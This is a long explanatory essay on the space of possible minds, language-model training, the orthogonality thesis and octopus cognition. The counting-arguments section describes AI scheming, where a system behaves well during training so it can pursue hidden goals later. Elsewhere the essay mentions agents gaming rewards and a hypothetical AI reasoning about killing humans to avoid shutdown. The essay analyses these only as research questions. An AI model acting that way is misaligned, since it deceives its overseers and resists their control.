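# Whether a radically different mind could be produced, and what it would mean for humanity's long-term future

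## What it means for a mind to be radically different

In his September 2026 essay *An Alien Mind*, Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist of OpenAI, warned of "an alien intellect exceeding our own". The word "alien" could refer to what such a system can do, what it wants, or what (if anything) it feels, and evidence about one may not be evidence about the others. The word also sets no standard of comparison, since it could equally describe an octopus, which nobody considers a threat to humanity's future.

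In the broad sense used here, a mind is a system that takes in information, represents the world and acts towards goals. It need not be conscious. A mind is radically different if it differs from all human minds far more than human minds differ from one another, and anyone who uses the phrase has to say in what respect the mind differs.

### The space of possible minds

The idea that minds might form a space, with human minds in one small part of it, goes back to a 1984 paper by Aaron Sloman, a philosopher and computer scientist at the University of Birmingham. As Philip Ball recounts in *The Book of Minds* (2022), Sloman started from familiar differences between adults and infants, between cultures, between humans and chimpanzees, dogs and mice, and between all of these and machines. Even two identical computers behave differently when running different programs.

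Sloman advised researchers to survey what different kinds of system can do instead of asking whether a given thing has a mind. They would list each system's abilities, including internal ones such as recognising a face or solving a problem, and then try to explain which mechanisms produce them. The survey would start with thermostats and engine speed controllers, which few people would call minds, and continue through bacteria and amoebae to animals and people.

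Sloman wrote of the space of possible systems, in words that Ball quotes, that "the space is not a continuum, nor is it a dichotomy". Systems can't be placed on a single line from thermostat to human, partly because they differ in several ways and partly because some of those differences come in steps. For example, a machine that can store a result and look it up later can do things that a machine without a store cannot, and gradual tuning cannot add a store. Systems also don't divide simply into minds and everything else, because there are many boundaries between kinds of system and no single one matters more than the rest.

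In later work Sloman added a second space, of "niches", meaning sets of requirements that a design has to meet. Judging a design against a niche usually means weighing trade-offs along several dimensions, and many different designs can succeed. On this view, a mind can be better or worse suited to particular requirements, but minds have no overall ranking.

Others have since described what the space of possible minds includes. Murray Shanahan, a professor of cognitive robotics and a researcher at the AI company DeepMind, gave a talk called *The Space of Possible Minds* (2018), in which he included extraterrestrial minds, minds that could have evolved but never did, and any artificial intelligence that anyone might build. In *The Universe of Minds* (2014), Roman Yampolskiy equated minds with software and argued that there are infinitely many of them.

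Infinitely many minds could all be very similar, since adding a single stored fact to a program strictly speaking makes it a different program. The infinite number of possible minds therefore doesn't establish how different they can be. Calling a mind "radically different" is a claim about distance, which can't be measured without coordinates. Ball pictures humans as a cloud of points, with chimpanzees in a cluster nearby and birds and octopuses scattered further out, but he grants that nobody yet knows what the coordinates are. His candidates include intelligence, memory, purpose and consciousness, and he suspects that intelligence is really several things.

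### Two axes: human-likeness and consciousness

Shanahan has offered a much simpler map, which plots how human-like a thing's behaviour is against its capacity for consciousness. In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025), the neuroscientist Anil Seth defines a system as conscious if it feels like something to be that system.

Humans sit high on both axes. A crow sits lower on human-likeness, though some of its behaviour looks familiar. Big Think describes a filmed experiment in which a crow had to get one tool in order to reach another. According to the New York Declaration on Animal Consciousness, reprinted in SelfAwarePatterns' *Consciousness must be adaptive* (2024), there is "strong scientific support" for conscious experience in birds.

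The octopus is further from us in body, habitat and nervous system. The declaration is more guarded about cephalopods, the group that includes octopuses, and says there is "at least a realistic possibility" that they are conscious. A review for the UK government was more confident. It assessed octopuses against eight neurological and behavioural criteria and, according to Shanahan (2024) in *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica*, found with high confidence that they met seven. He calls the octopus only mildly exotic compared with the other minds that might be possible.

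A language model, an AI system that developers train to predict text and then usually train further to act as an assistant, is harder to place. Its position on the human-likeness axis is fairly definite, but its position on the consciousness axis could fall anywhere in a wide range. Its verbal behaviour is very humanlike. *Behaviourism's Revenge* (Henry Shevlin, 2025) describes a change over ten years from powerful but "deeply un-humanlike" tools to systems that capture much of the complexity of human talk. Shanahan holds that a chatbot which only exchanges text is not even a candidate for consciousness, because we cannot meet it in a shared world, watch what it approaches or avoids, and so come to see purposes in its movements, though he thinks a robot body or a virtual one might change this. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel argues in his book draft *AI and Consciousness* that we do not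 know whether such systems are conscious, and that we will have built thousands or millions of disputably conscious systems before we do.

Shanahan calls it foolish to plot minds in this way, but does so to make a point about the region where human-likeness is very low and consciousness is above zero. He expects that region to be empty. He argues that our words for consciousness get their meaning from behaviour that people can observe together. If a thing's behaviour stayed wholly unintelligible to us, those words would not apply to it, and there would be no hidden fact about whether it was conscious. Seth disagrees. He holds that there is such a fact, and that social or linguistic agreement does not determine it. If he is right, the region could contain conscious minds, perhaps the strangest ones, that we would never recognise because we could find no evidence of their consciousness.

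Another difficulty with the human-likeness axis is that it records behaviour but not the mechanism that produces it. A language model presents a persona, a character with apparent beliefs and traits, but Shanahan thinks the underlying model is simultaneously playing all the characters that fit the conversation so far. A user can rewind the conversation and draw a different continuation, which may belong to a different character, but nobody can do that with a person. Shanahan therefore concludes that the behaviour is very human-like on the surface and that what goes on beneath is "radically exotic". Ball (2026), in a talk also titled *The Space of Possible Minds*, would abandon the axis altogether because he thinks we should stop treating the human mind as the standard for all others.

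Much of this mismatch comes from how developers train language models, which learn from human text through a process that is not human. Developers start with a neural network, a mathematical function with a vast number of adjustable values, and a very large body of text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network reads a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training program computes a penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the actual next token, so the penalty is largest when that probability was lowest. It then adjusts every value slightly in the direction that would have reduced the penalty, and repeats the step an enormous number of times. This produces a base model, which can continue almost any text. Developers next fine-tune the base model to follow instructions in a dialogue and to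 reflect human raters' judgements on matters such as toxicity and bias. More recently they have added large amounts of reinforcement learning, in which the model reasons in writing, attempts a task and receives a reward if it succeeds. Graders, usually other AI systems, also reward conduct that fits a written specification. Pachocki describes the outcome as "grown more than designed", and researchers can identify small mechanisms inside the system but cannot fully explain how it works as a whole.

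### Five ways for a mind to differ

Two axes leave out much, including what a mind wants and how it thinks. It is more useful to distinguish five ways a mind can differ from ours and ask whether each can vary while others stay the same.

A mind may have a different profile of abilities. Dolphins find their way by echolocation, and some birds sense the Earth's magnetic field. Minds that differ in ability need not differ as much in experience. Ball suggests that babies are less intelligent than adults but do not experience less. AI systems have uneven abilities partly because, as Pachocki notes, current training algorithms improve easily measured capabilities faster than others. He adds that a system can be very useful or very dangerous without matching people at everything, as long as it surpasses them at enough things.

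A mind with ordinary abilities could still be radically different if it had a goal that no human lives by. For example, a system might have the skills of a competent office manager but only one final goal, to compute further digits of pi. It would book meetings and pay invoices much as a person would, for as long as this earned it more computing time. The orthogonality thesis, which philosophers dispute, holds that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal. Alignment, the degree to which an AI system's goals and conduct fit what humans intend and value, mainly concerns this kind of difference.

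A mind may also reach ideas that people have not. In 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo played a move against the Go champion Lee Sedol that commentators at first took for a mistake. AlphaGo estimated the chance of a human choosing that move at about one in 10,000. Yet it was trying to win under the same rules as Lee, and although the idea was new to strong players, they could see afterwards what the move had achieved and discuss it in familiar terms.

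The concepts that a mind thinks with are harder to observe. Shanahan describes DQN, an early DeepMind program that learned Atari video games from scratch and reached human level or better in many of them. He watched it learn Space Invaders, where it moved its gunship about uselessly for hours before it began to play well. In his judgement, DQN did not understand the game as a person does, in terms of objects that move and obey a few simple rules. On this view, it shared a human player's goal and eventually the skill, but not the concepts. The case is evidence about one early program, not about current language models.

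Finally, a mind's experience could differ from ours, if it has any. Shanahan imagines an AI that is aware of its surroundings but feels no emotion and cannot suffer. Such a system might describe a street as accurately as we do and choose the same route along it. In *Low-Res Consciousness*, Helen Yetter-Chappell asks how radically an AI's experience might differ from ours, and points out that we have little to go on, because everything we know about a bat's physiology does not reveal what it is like to be one.

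A mind can differ in one of these five respects without differing in all of them, though the five are related. A mind with very different concepts, for example, would probably reach some different ideas too. Some people will suspect that the five cannot be separated. Schwitzgebel, on his blog The Splintered Mind (2019), describes the view that experience, preference, feeling, comprehension and choice arrive as a single package, which a dog has and a stone lacks. He doubts it because a human foetus and infant develop gradually, and it is hard to name the moment when the whole package could have switched on. His argument works well against a sudden switch, but less well against the idea that the features grow together at roughly the same rate. Answering that idea requires cases such as DQN, where one feature is present without another.

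### The long-term future and existential catastrophe

Most of the concern about such minds is about the long-term future, meaning the whole period in which humanity or its descendants could exist. That period might last for millions of years and include far more people than have lived so far. An existential catastrophe is human extinction or the permanent loss of most of that future's potential.

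The definition of an existential catastrophe depends mostly on permanence. A war that killed a billion people would be among the worst events in history, but it would not be an existential catastrophe if the survivors rebuilt over the following centuries. A dictatorship that nobody could ever overthrow might be one, even if it killed no one in taking power. Losing control of an AI system for a week would count only if the damage permanently closed off most of humanity's future.

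There are three separate questions: whether a radically different mind is possible, whether the methods AI companies now use would produce one, and what would follow for humanity if they did. Such a mind may be possible in principle even if a process that starts with human text could not produce it. Training on that text might make a system's concepts and aims more like those of humans, or it might give the system little more than a human way of talking.

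The consequences depend on which of the five differences is present. A system with strange experiences and familiar goals might raise hard questions about its welfare but pose little danger. A system that shared our concepts and talked like us, but had great abilities and goals that fit badly with ours, could be very dangerous, and people might easily trust it. Close resemblance to us would not make a powerful system safe either, because people with ordinary minds have used great power to do terrible things.

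## Philosophical arguments about which minds are possible

Philosophers have mostly asked whether a radically different mind is possible. Some writers go further and argue that a newly built mind would probably be nothing like ours, because the range of possible minds is so large.

### The argument from size

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on the dangers of advanced AI, gave the best-known version in 2008. In *The Design Space of Minds-in-General*, an essay on the site Read the Sequences, he describes a map on which all human minds fit into a tiny dot. An ellipse around the dot holds "transhuman" minds, which might be far more intelligent than us but would still be people as we understand the word. A larger region holds the "posthuman" minds that transhumans could grow into. The rest of the map holds minds in general, including AI systems too odd to count as even posthuman.

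The dot is small because sexual reproduction shuffles the parents' genes in each child. The complicated parts of the body and brain therefore have to be much the same in everyone, or they would stop working together. Evolution also rarely changes a gene on which many others depend. Yudkowsky's example is ATP synthase, a rotating molecular machine that has stayed essentially the same for two billion years and works in animals, plants and bacteria. AI designs have no common ancestry to keep them similar, and he thinks two of them might be less alike than a person and a petunia.

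We may overestimate how much human minds differ from one another. In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) argues that the political theorist Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill seem very different only because we are used to comparing humans with other humans. Their brains would look nearly identical, even under a microscope. Bostrom concedes in a footnote that differences that look small can have large effects on how a brain works.

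Yudkowsky argues that if a mind's complete design fits into a trillion bits, there are roughly two to the power of a trillion such designs. Each one is a possible counterexample to the claim that all minds do something, or that none do, so he concludes that we should avoid such claims.

This is good advice, but some generalisations hold for all the designs. The designs are not independent trials, and a large number of them counts against a generalisation only if nothing rules out exceptions. Alan Turing proved that no program can determine, for every program and every input, whether that program will eventually stop. If minds are programs, this limit applies to all of them, however many there are.

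Yampolskiy removes the trillion-bit limit. He starts from materialism, the view that everything about a mind depends on physical processes, and infers that accurate software simulations of animal and human minds must be possible. Minds are then a kind of program. A program is a string of ones and zeros, which can be read as a whole number, so each mind has its own number and minds form a list. The list never ends, because one can always make a new mind by changing a fact an existing mind remembers, or by adding another nanosecond's delay to each step of its thinking.

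It is hard to say what counts as a mind. Yampolskiy considers counting a universal Turing machine, a simple device that can run any program. The smallest he mentions uses only 22 instructions. He also notes that Rice's theorem, a result in computer science, rules out any general procedure for checking whether a program is a mind.

He describes human minds as a small, finite part of the whole. But changing one fact at a time in a single human-like program, given enough extra memory, would also produce an endless list of human-like minds. These could be paired one to one with the strange minds, so having infinitely many possible minds doesn't mean that the strange ones outnumber the human-like ones.

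Yampolskiy also argues that humans could never fully understand some minds. A human mind has a finite number of possible states, and some programs have more, so we could not match each of their states with one of ours. This is true if full understanding means keeping a complete copy in one's head, but people usually need much less than that to understand something. A spectator can know that a chess program is attacking the queen without being able to hold all its calculations in mind.

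### From a count to a probability

The number of possible minds gives no probability until we specify how minds are drawn from them. If the possible minds form an infinite list, they can't all be equally likely, because any chance above zero, repeated for every mind, would add up to more than 100%, and a chance of zero would add up to nothing. Any way of drawing minds from the list therefore favours some over others. Some finite group of minds must also have at least 99% of the probability, and we can't tell from the length of the list whether that group is human-like.

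A small example shows how much depends on the method. Suppose that only sixteen minds are possible and that two of them have human-like goals and concepts. Those two have programs of 8 bits each, because human goals and concepts take a lot of information to specify. Of the other fourteen, four have very simple 3-bit programs and ten have 6-bit programs.

If all sixteen are equally likely, the chance of a human-like mind is 2 in 16, or 12.5%.

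Alternatively, shorter programs might be more likely. A common rule gives a program of *L* bits a weight of 2 to the power of −*L*, which is the chance of producing it by tossing a coin for each bit. Each 3-bit program has a weight of 1/8, each 6-bit program 1/64 and each 8-bit program 1/256. The two human-like minds have a total weight of 2/256 and the others have 168/256, so the chance of a human-like mind is 2 in 170, or about 1.2%.

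Training on human text changes the answer again. A simple model of training keeps the weights for shortness and multiplies each one by the probability that mind would have given to a sample of text. Suppose the sample is ten words long, and the human-like minds give each correct next word a probability of 1/2 while the others give it 1/4. The human-like minds then give the whole sample a probability 2^10, or 1,024, times higher than the others do. If the others' weights are held fixed, the weight of the human-like minds rises from 2 to 2,048, and their chance becomes 2,048 in 2,216, or about 92%.

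| Kind of mind | Equal weights | Weighted by shortness | After training on human text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 human-like (8 bits each) | 2 | 2 | 2,048 |
| 4 simple, unlike us (3 bits each) | 4 | 128 | 128 |
| 10 longer, unlike us (6 bits each) | 10 | 40 | 40 |
| **Chance of a human-like mind** | **12.5%** | **1.2%** | **92%** |

The 92% assumes that only human-like minds are good at predicting human text. A program with quite different goals might predict it equally well, as an actor can convincingly play someone he despises. If one of the 6-bit programs does this, its weight becomes 4,096, and the chance of a human-like mind falls to about 32%. The numbers are arbitrary, and real training is more complicated than reweighting a list, but the chance changed even though the set of minds did not.

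Even "shortness" is ambiguous, because a program's length depends on the language it is written in. In a language with a built-in command for "human-like mind", those two programs would be the shortest of all. The AI safety researcher Joe Carlsmith complains that discussions of simplicity are often vague about what it means and how training is supposed to favour it.

### The dispute over counting arguments

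A "counting argument" is any inference from "there are more Xs than Ys" to "we will probably get an X". Most of the dispute has been about scheming, in which an AI system behaves well during training so that it can pursue other goals later. In the argument Carlsmith set out in a report on scheming, an honest system needs fairly specific goals to earn high reward, while a schemer can have almost any long-term goal, since behaving well in training helps to protect whatever it wants. There are therefore more possible schemers than honest systems and, other things being equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer.

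In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope (2024) reply that the same reasoning would show that neural networks can't learn arithmetic. They consider a network that learns to add pairs of four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million possible pairs, and a function that gets all the examples right could still give any of 19,999 answers to each of the others. The functions that fail on new sums outnumber those that succeed by a margin too large for standard mathematical software to handle. Networks do learn to add numbers they have not seen, although the counting argument implies that they should memorise their examples and fail on everything else.

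A neural network can fit its training data and still do badly on new data. Belrose and Pope report that Tom Goldstein and colleagues found such networks by rewarding a network for doing badly on data held back from training. These networks scored almost perfectly on their training data but below 53% on new data, where guessing would score 50%. Ordinary training passed close to many of them but ended at a network that scored 98.5% on new data.

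Belrose and Pope trace the error to the principle of indifference, which tells us to treat all possibilities as equally likely unless we have a reason not to. The rule works for the six faces of a die because people make dice to land on each face equally often. If we applied it to every angle at which a die could come to rest, we would expect dice to end up balanced on their corners. They conclude that the probability of scheming arising spontaneously is perhaps 0.1%. The comparison with arithmetic can't support that figure on its own, since refuting one argument for scheming does not make scheming unlikely. They also offer other reasons, including evidence that networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change a little.

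Several commenters on the post defended counting. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, argued that Belrose and Pope should have counted the settings of a network's adjustable values rather than the functions those settings produce. Many settings produce the same function, and simple functions correspond to more settings than complicated ones. If we count settings, a rule such as addition is not rare, and the counting argument correctly predicts that networks will learn it. Another commenter claimed that counting still favours strange goals, because a program that leaves its goal to chance is shorter than one that spells out helpfulness.

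A sceptic in the same discussion asked what counting the possibilities adds once they are weighted by simplicity. If a coin lands heads 600 times in 1,000 tosses, almost every possible guess about its bias is wrong, yet we can be confident that the bias is near 0.6. The sceptic also cited an experiment in which a program learned a video game whose coin always lay at the right-hand edge. The program learned to run right instead of seeking the coin, so it did acquire the wrong goal. But moving the coin in a couple of per cent of the training rounds corrected this, even though countless bizarre goals also fitted the new rounds.

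A more recent post, *Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026), applies a nineteenth-century puzzle by the mathematician Joseph Bertrand. The puzzle is to find the chance that a random straight line across a circle is longer than a side of an equilateral triangle drawn inside the circle with its corners on the edge. The answer is 1/3 if we pick the two ends of the line at random, 1/2 if we pick a random point along a radius and draw the line through it at a right angle to the radius, and 1/4 if we pick the line's midpoint at random inside the circle. The answers differ because each method gives equal weight to a different set of possibilities.

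One reader objected that friendly goals would take up a tiny share of the space under almost any reasonable method. The author replied that this was a counting argument about counting arguments, and gave the example of mice. Hardly any of the possible sets of DNA that would produce something at least as intelligent as a mouse would produce legs, but evolution gave mice legs because legs are useful to animals that live on land.

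The author still allows that counting possible goals gives some evidence, and this seems right when we know very little else. If a stranger borrows one book from a library with ten thousand novels and fifty cookery books, we should guess that it was a novel, unless we know that the stranger is a chef. Developers know a good deal about how they train AI systems, so a count of possible goals should carry much less weight for those systems than for a mind whose origin we knew nothing about.

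In a later argument about training, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares claim that present methods would give AI systems preferences very different from ours, and they draw an analogy with evolution. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* replies that this claim is not rooted in evidence. The number of possible minds cannot resolve this dispute, because it is about what training does.

### Whether we could recognise a wholly alien mind

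The American philosopher Donald Davidson reached an almost opposite conclusion by asking how we could tell that something had a mind. In *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974), he attacked the idea that other people or creatures might divide up the world so differently that we could not express their thoughts at all. He associated each way of dividing up the world with a language, so a wholly alien way would come with a language that we could not translate even in part.

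But if we could not even begin to translate a creature's noises, we would have no better reason to call them an untranslatable language than to say that they were not speech. To treat them as speech, we have to suppose that some of them are assertions, and that the creature makes them because of what it believes and wants. Working out what it believes and wants is already a start on translating them.

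Davidson imagines trying to reach the alien language in stages. We can translate Saturnian, and Saturnians can translate Plutonian, but we can't translate Plutonian. Enough small differences might then add up to a complete difference. He replies that we would have to know that the Saturnians were translating. They might tell us so, but then we would wonder whether we had understood their word for "translate".

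He makes a related point about partial differences. Suppose a friend who knows about boats calls a ketch, a boat with two masts, a yawl, which is a similar boat whose rear mast stands further back. The friend may have misjudged the mast's position, or may use the word differently from us. We can decide which only by assuming that the friend is right about most other things. To interpret anyone, we have to find that they largely agree with us about the world, and differences make sense only given that agreement.

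Davidson's argument is about which minds we could recognise. It limits which minds are possible only if every mind must be recognisable to us. The argument is also about creatures that speak. Davidson believed that thought requires language, but a mind in the broad sense used here only has to represent the world and act towards goals. In *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being*, Shanahan (2025) similarly denies that anything wholly unintelligible to us could count as conscious, however complex its behaviour.

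The American philosopher Thomas Nagel took the opposite view to Davidson. In *What Is It Like to Be a Bat?* (1974), he assumed that bats have experiences and asked whether we could know what those are like. Bats find their way by sonar, which resembles none of our senses. We can imagine hanging upside down in an attic and catching insects in our mouths, but that only tells us what it would be like for us to behave as a bat does. Nagel inferred that there are probably facts "beyond the reach of human concepts", a phrase that Shanahan quotes to argue against it. On Nagel's view, Martians who could not imagine human experience would be wrong to conclude that we had none.

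Thomas Nagel answered Davidson directly in *The View from Nowhere* (1986). Some people never develop mentally beyond the age of nine and can't understand general relativity. If everyone were like that, he argued, general relativity would be just as true, and other beings could still understand it. Similarly, there might be beings who can understand things we can't, just as we can understand things a nine-year-old can't.

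Davidson's argument excludes, at most, a mind that has nothing in common with ours. Even if he is right, a mind could share enough with us for interpretation to begin and still go far beyond us in its concepts or experience. A nine-year-old and a physicist, for example, can talk about dinner and the weather. This is enough for each to recognise that the other has a mind, and it meets Davidson's demand for a background of agreement, yet the physicist has concepts that the child can't follow. Similarly, we can see what a bat hunts and avoids without knowing how its sonar feels.

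His argument also does little to exclude strange goals. A machine that wanted only paperclips would be rather easy to interpret, because it would believe ordinary things about steel, factories and people, and we could explain nearly everything it did once we knew its goal.

### Whether a mind needs a living body

Seth's *The Mythology Of Conscious AI* suggests a different objection to Yampolskiy's step from materialism to programs. Seth accepts that AI systems are arguably already intelligent in some ways, but thinks that consciousness probably requires life. He doubts that anyone could separate what a brain does from the brain itself, as engineers can separate software from the machine that runs it. For example, Chaitanya Chintaluri and Tim Vogels found that some neurons appear to fire in order to clear the waste products of their own metabolism, so a perfect silicon replacement would need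 a metabolism too. Seth also thinks that the brain's primary function is to keep the body alive, and that emotions and moods arise from its predictions about the body's condition.

Seth argues that a simulated brain would have no experiences, just as a simulated rainstorm makes nothing wet, unless consciousness is itself a kind of computation. A person can therefore believe that the mind is entirely physical and still deny that a program could have all its properties. Seth describes his position as a minority view and says he has no conclusive argument for it.

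If he is right, today's kind of digital computer could not have any experiences, strange or familiar, and copying a person's brain into software would not preserve that person's inner life. Strange experiences would still be possible in living or partly living things, such as lab-grown brain tissue, and he worries more about those than about chatbots. His view does not limit the abilities or goals a digital system could have.

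### The orthogonality thesis

The orthogonality thesis, which Bostrom named and stated in 2012, holds that "more or less any level of intelligence could in principle be combined" with almost any final goal. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake. If the thesis is correct, a very intelligent system could in principle have goals that no human shares.

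The words "more or less" allow for a few exceptions. A very simple system might not have enough memory to hold a complicated goal, and a system that could modify itself and whose main goal was to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. The words "in principle" matter more, because Bostrom says in a footnote that the thesis is about which combinations of intelligence and goals are logically possible. The thesis doesn't imply that giving a superintelligence (a system far better than the best humans at nearly every intellectual task) any goal we chose would be easy in practice.

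A chess program's goal can be reversed without changing how it plans. The program searches through possible moves for those that lead to a win. If a programmer swaps the values of winning and losing, the same search will look for ways to get checkmated. Nobody disputes this for chess programs, but people disagree about whether it holds for systems intelligent enough to think about what they are doing.

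In *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, Cooper (2022) complains that people defend the claim about possibility and then proceed as if they had established a stronger one. One such claim is that AI has a substantial chance of being unfriendly, which Cooper finds plausible but in need of argument. Another, which Cooper thinks is much harder to defend, is that we should expect almost no relationship between intelligence and motivation, so that alignment is extremely unlikely to succeed.

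Bostrom's paper itself contains a claim of the stronger kind, that it would be easier to build an AI that counted grains of sand or calculated digits of pi than one with human-like values. This is plausible if a programmer has to write the goal by hand, since "calculate pi" takes one line and nobody has managed to write down human values. The claim is less obvious for systems that learn from large amounts of human writing, and it does not follow from the thesis.

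The usual case for the thesis comes from David Hume, the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher, who argued that reason alone never motivates anyone to act. A man can work out that a bottle contains poison, but whether he drinks from it depends on whether he wants to live. Hume held that it would not be contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratch on one's finger. If he was right, a system could learn every fact without acquiring a new final goal.

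Bostrom does not think the thesis depends on Hume's theory of motivation. Even if some beliefs can motivate by themselves, an agent might have other desires strong enough to override them. It might also be highly intelligent without forming those beliefs, or be so alien that it has nothing quite like beliefs and desires. He borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his own pain except when it will fall on a future Tuesday. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over the mildest pain on Wednesday. Parfit considered this irrational. Bostrom takes no position on that, but notes that the man could still be excellent at planning.

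### Objections to the thesis, and replies

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, accept the thesis for intelligence in Bostrom's narrow sense, but object to its use in the argument that AI threatens humanity's existence. That argument combines the thesis with the claim that superintelligent AI would escape human control. They say the second claim requires a general intelligence like ours, only greater, and a general intelligence can think about its goals as well as how to reach them. For example, an adult playing chess with a small child may decide that it would be better to lose. If the argument switches between these two senses of "intelligence", it is invalid.

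Müller and Cannon illustrate this with an imaginary program called AlphaGo+++, a vastly improved version of the Go-playing program AlphaGo. In the usual story, AlphaGo+++ could work out that it can't win if someone turns it off and that killing all humans would improve its chances, but it could not arrive at the thought that some things matter more than winning at Go. They see no principled reason to allow the first two thoughts and rule out the third.

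In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, Dung answers that the thesis concerns motives and is compatible with any amount of moral understanding. A superintelligence could be the best moral philosopher in the world and still care only about paperclips. It could reconsider its goal, but it would judge any proposed change by its existing goal, and a system that stopped wanting paperclips would normally make fewer of them. AlphaGo+++ could therefore think that some things matter more than Go without that thought affecting what it did.

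This reply rebuts the claim that a superintelligence must be moral. It is less convincing about what such a system would probably be like, because people do revise goals that once seemed fundamental to them. Dung suggests that humans' real final goals may be basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which we do not revise. But hunger strikers have starved themselves to death for political causes, so people can override even a basic drive. He is more convincing when he says that AI systems and humans are very different, and that what is true of our motives may not be true of theirs.

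Dung reports an argument by the moral philosopher Peter Railton about which minds are likely. Railton suggests that learning to respond to moral considerations and learning to respond to evidence in general may depend on each other, and he points to the cognitive deficits of psychopaths. If he is right, systems that become highly intelligent would also tend to become responsive to moral considerations. Dung again replies that understanding morality is different from caring about it. But Railton suggests that the two may develop together, and only a study of how systems actually learn could show whether they do.

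Some philosophers appeal to moral realism, the view that there are moral truths that do not depend on what anyone thinks. The mathematician Olle Häggström set out the argument in 2018. If moral truths exist and can be known, a superintelligence would know them. If moral internalism is also true, so that anyone who sincerely judges that they ought to do something is thereby motivated to do it, the superintelligence would be motivated to act morally.

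These premises are fairly popular. In a 2020 survey that Dung cites, about 65% of specialists in the foundations of ethics accepted or leaned towards moral realism, and 41% accepted or leaned towards internalism. Fewer probably accept both, because realists are more likely than others to reject internalism.

Dung replies that internalism is a claim about what should be called a "moral judgement". An internalist can accept that a professor might write excellent books on ethics and feel no inclination to act on them, but would say that the professor is only using moral words, not really making moral judgements. An internalist would say the same about a superintelligence that declared killing to be wrong and then turned everyone into paperclips, but Dung remarks that this is not comforting.

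In *Superintelligence as Superethical* (2017), the American philosopher Steve Petersen argues that a superintelligence that has to learn complex final goals must in effect reason about what its goals are. He argues that it would also see especially clearly that there is no sharp line between one agent's goals and another's, such as between its own and those of its later versions. Reasoning that tries to make all these goals fit together could turn out to be ethical reasoning. The argument does not cover systems with simple, fixed goals, which would not need to work out what their goals are. Some agents' goals may also be clearly distinct even if there is no sharp line between them. A person can easily tell their own plans from a stranger's, even though there is no exact moment at which they become their future self.

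Dung thinks that critics would do better to show that some abilities can only develop in a system with particular goals. Current training methods offer little support for this claim, because reinforcement learning can make a system good at earning almost any reward that developers choose, whether or not the reward makes sense. Video game programs, for example, have learned to circle endlessly because doing so earned points. But Dung leaves open whether rewarding almost anything could also produce the wide abilities of a superintelligence, or whether only certain rewards could. If only certain rewards could, the range of goals such systems might have would also be limited.

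In the chess program, the goal sits in one place, and a programmer can change it without changing the planning. Belrose and Pope expect trained networks to lack this separation, because learning methods suited to a particular task is usually more efficient than keeping a planner ready for every possible goal. If they are right, a system's goals and skills develop together during training, though this would not rule out any combination of intelligence and goals.

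### What argument alone can settle

One consistent description is enough to show that a kind of mind is logically possible. An intelligent machine that counts grains of sand seems to meet this standard, but the standard is low, and nobody knows whether engineers could build such a machine. Proofs can also rule out some minds. Turing, for example, proved that no program can always tell whether other programs will stop. Ruling out a mind by definition may be less useful than it looks. We could decide that a system whose behaviour makes no sense to us does not have a mind, but this would not change what the system does.

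How likely a particular kind of mind is depends on the process that produces it. Philosophical argument can identify which facts about that process matter, such as whether a system that learns to understand people also comes to care about them, and whether very different rewards can lead to the same broad abilities. Researchers can investigate both questions by training systems and examining the results. Evolution is another such process, and it has produced intelligent animals more than once.

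## Evidence from animals whose intelligence evolved separately

Animals provide the only natural test of whether intelligence has to take one form. If two groups became intelligent independently, the traits they share may be ones that intelligent animals need, and their differences show how much can vary. The test fails if their last common ancestor was already intelligent, because both groups might have inherited the shared traits from it.

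Octopuses meet this condition easily. Their last common ancestor with vertebrates (animals with backbones) was probably a worm-like creature with a rudimentary nervous system and patches of light-sensitive cells, according to Scientific American's *Do octopus brains work like humans’* (2026). It lived more than 500 million years ago, or more than 600 million by some estimates. Birds are much closer relatives of ours. Their last common ancestor with mammals lived about 320 million years ago, looked something like a lizard, and already had the main divisions of a vertebrate brain.

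### How much an octopus's arms do alone

An octopus has about 500 million neurons, roughly as many as a dog. In *Where Is It Like to Be an Octopus?*, Carls-Diamante (2022) puts about 350 million of them in the eight arms and only 45 to 50 million in the central brain, with most of the rest in the lobes that process vision. Only about 30,000 nerve fibres connect the arms to the brain. With more than 10,000 arm neurons for every fibre, the arms can't send the brain everything they sense, and the brain probably can't direct every muscle.

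When an octopus reaches for something, a bend travels along the arm towards the tip. In *Control of octopus arm extension by a peripheral motor program* (2001), Sumbre, Gutfreund and colleagues cut the connection between arm and brain, then stimulated the arm by touch or electricity. It extended in almost exactly the normal way. They concluded that the arm's own nerves contain the basic program for the movement, which would leave the brain to decide when to reach and in what direction.

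In early studies, the suckers on severed arms went on grasping whatever touched them for up to three hours. *Designing Brains for Pain* describes another experiment, in which severed arms accepted a sardine but rejected one soaked in bitter quinine.

The human spinal cord can pull a foot away from a sharp object without waiting for the brain, so similar responses in an octopus's arms don't show that each arm has a small mind of its own. *Lessons for Robotics From the Control Architecture of the Octopus* makes the same comparison. The octopus's brain also regulates the rejection of bad food. When experimenters removed the upper part of the brain, octopuses could no longer reject objects, but they kept this ability if one region of that part was spared.

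A better test is whether an arm can learn by itself. OIST's *Do octopuses' arms have a mind of their own?* describes a 2020 test by Tamar Gutnick and colleagues, who used a Y-shaped tube into which an octopus could put a single arm. The octopus could see neither the arm nor the food. Both branches contained food, but a net blocked it in one of them. Five of six octopuses learned which way to push. The team then gave six others a tube with one rough branch and one smooth branch, and varied which texture was on the left. Five of these six also learned, by feeling their way slowly before choosing a branch.

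Once an octopus had learned either task, it could also do the task with arms it had never used in the maze. If each arm learned separately, a new arm would have had to start from the beginning. The learning therefore seems to take place in the brain, using information that only the arm can supply.

The arms may still remember something. Carls-Diamante reports a proposal that an arm can store a record of its recent activity for minutes, perhaps up to an hour, and suggests that each arm might have experiences of its own. Nobody has found a way to test that suggestion.

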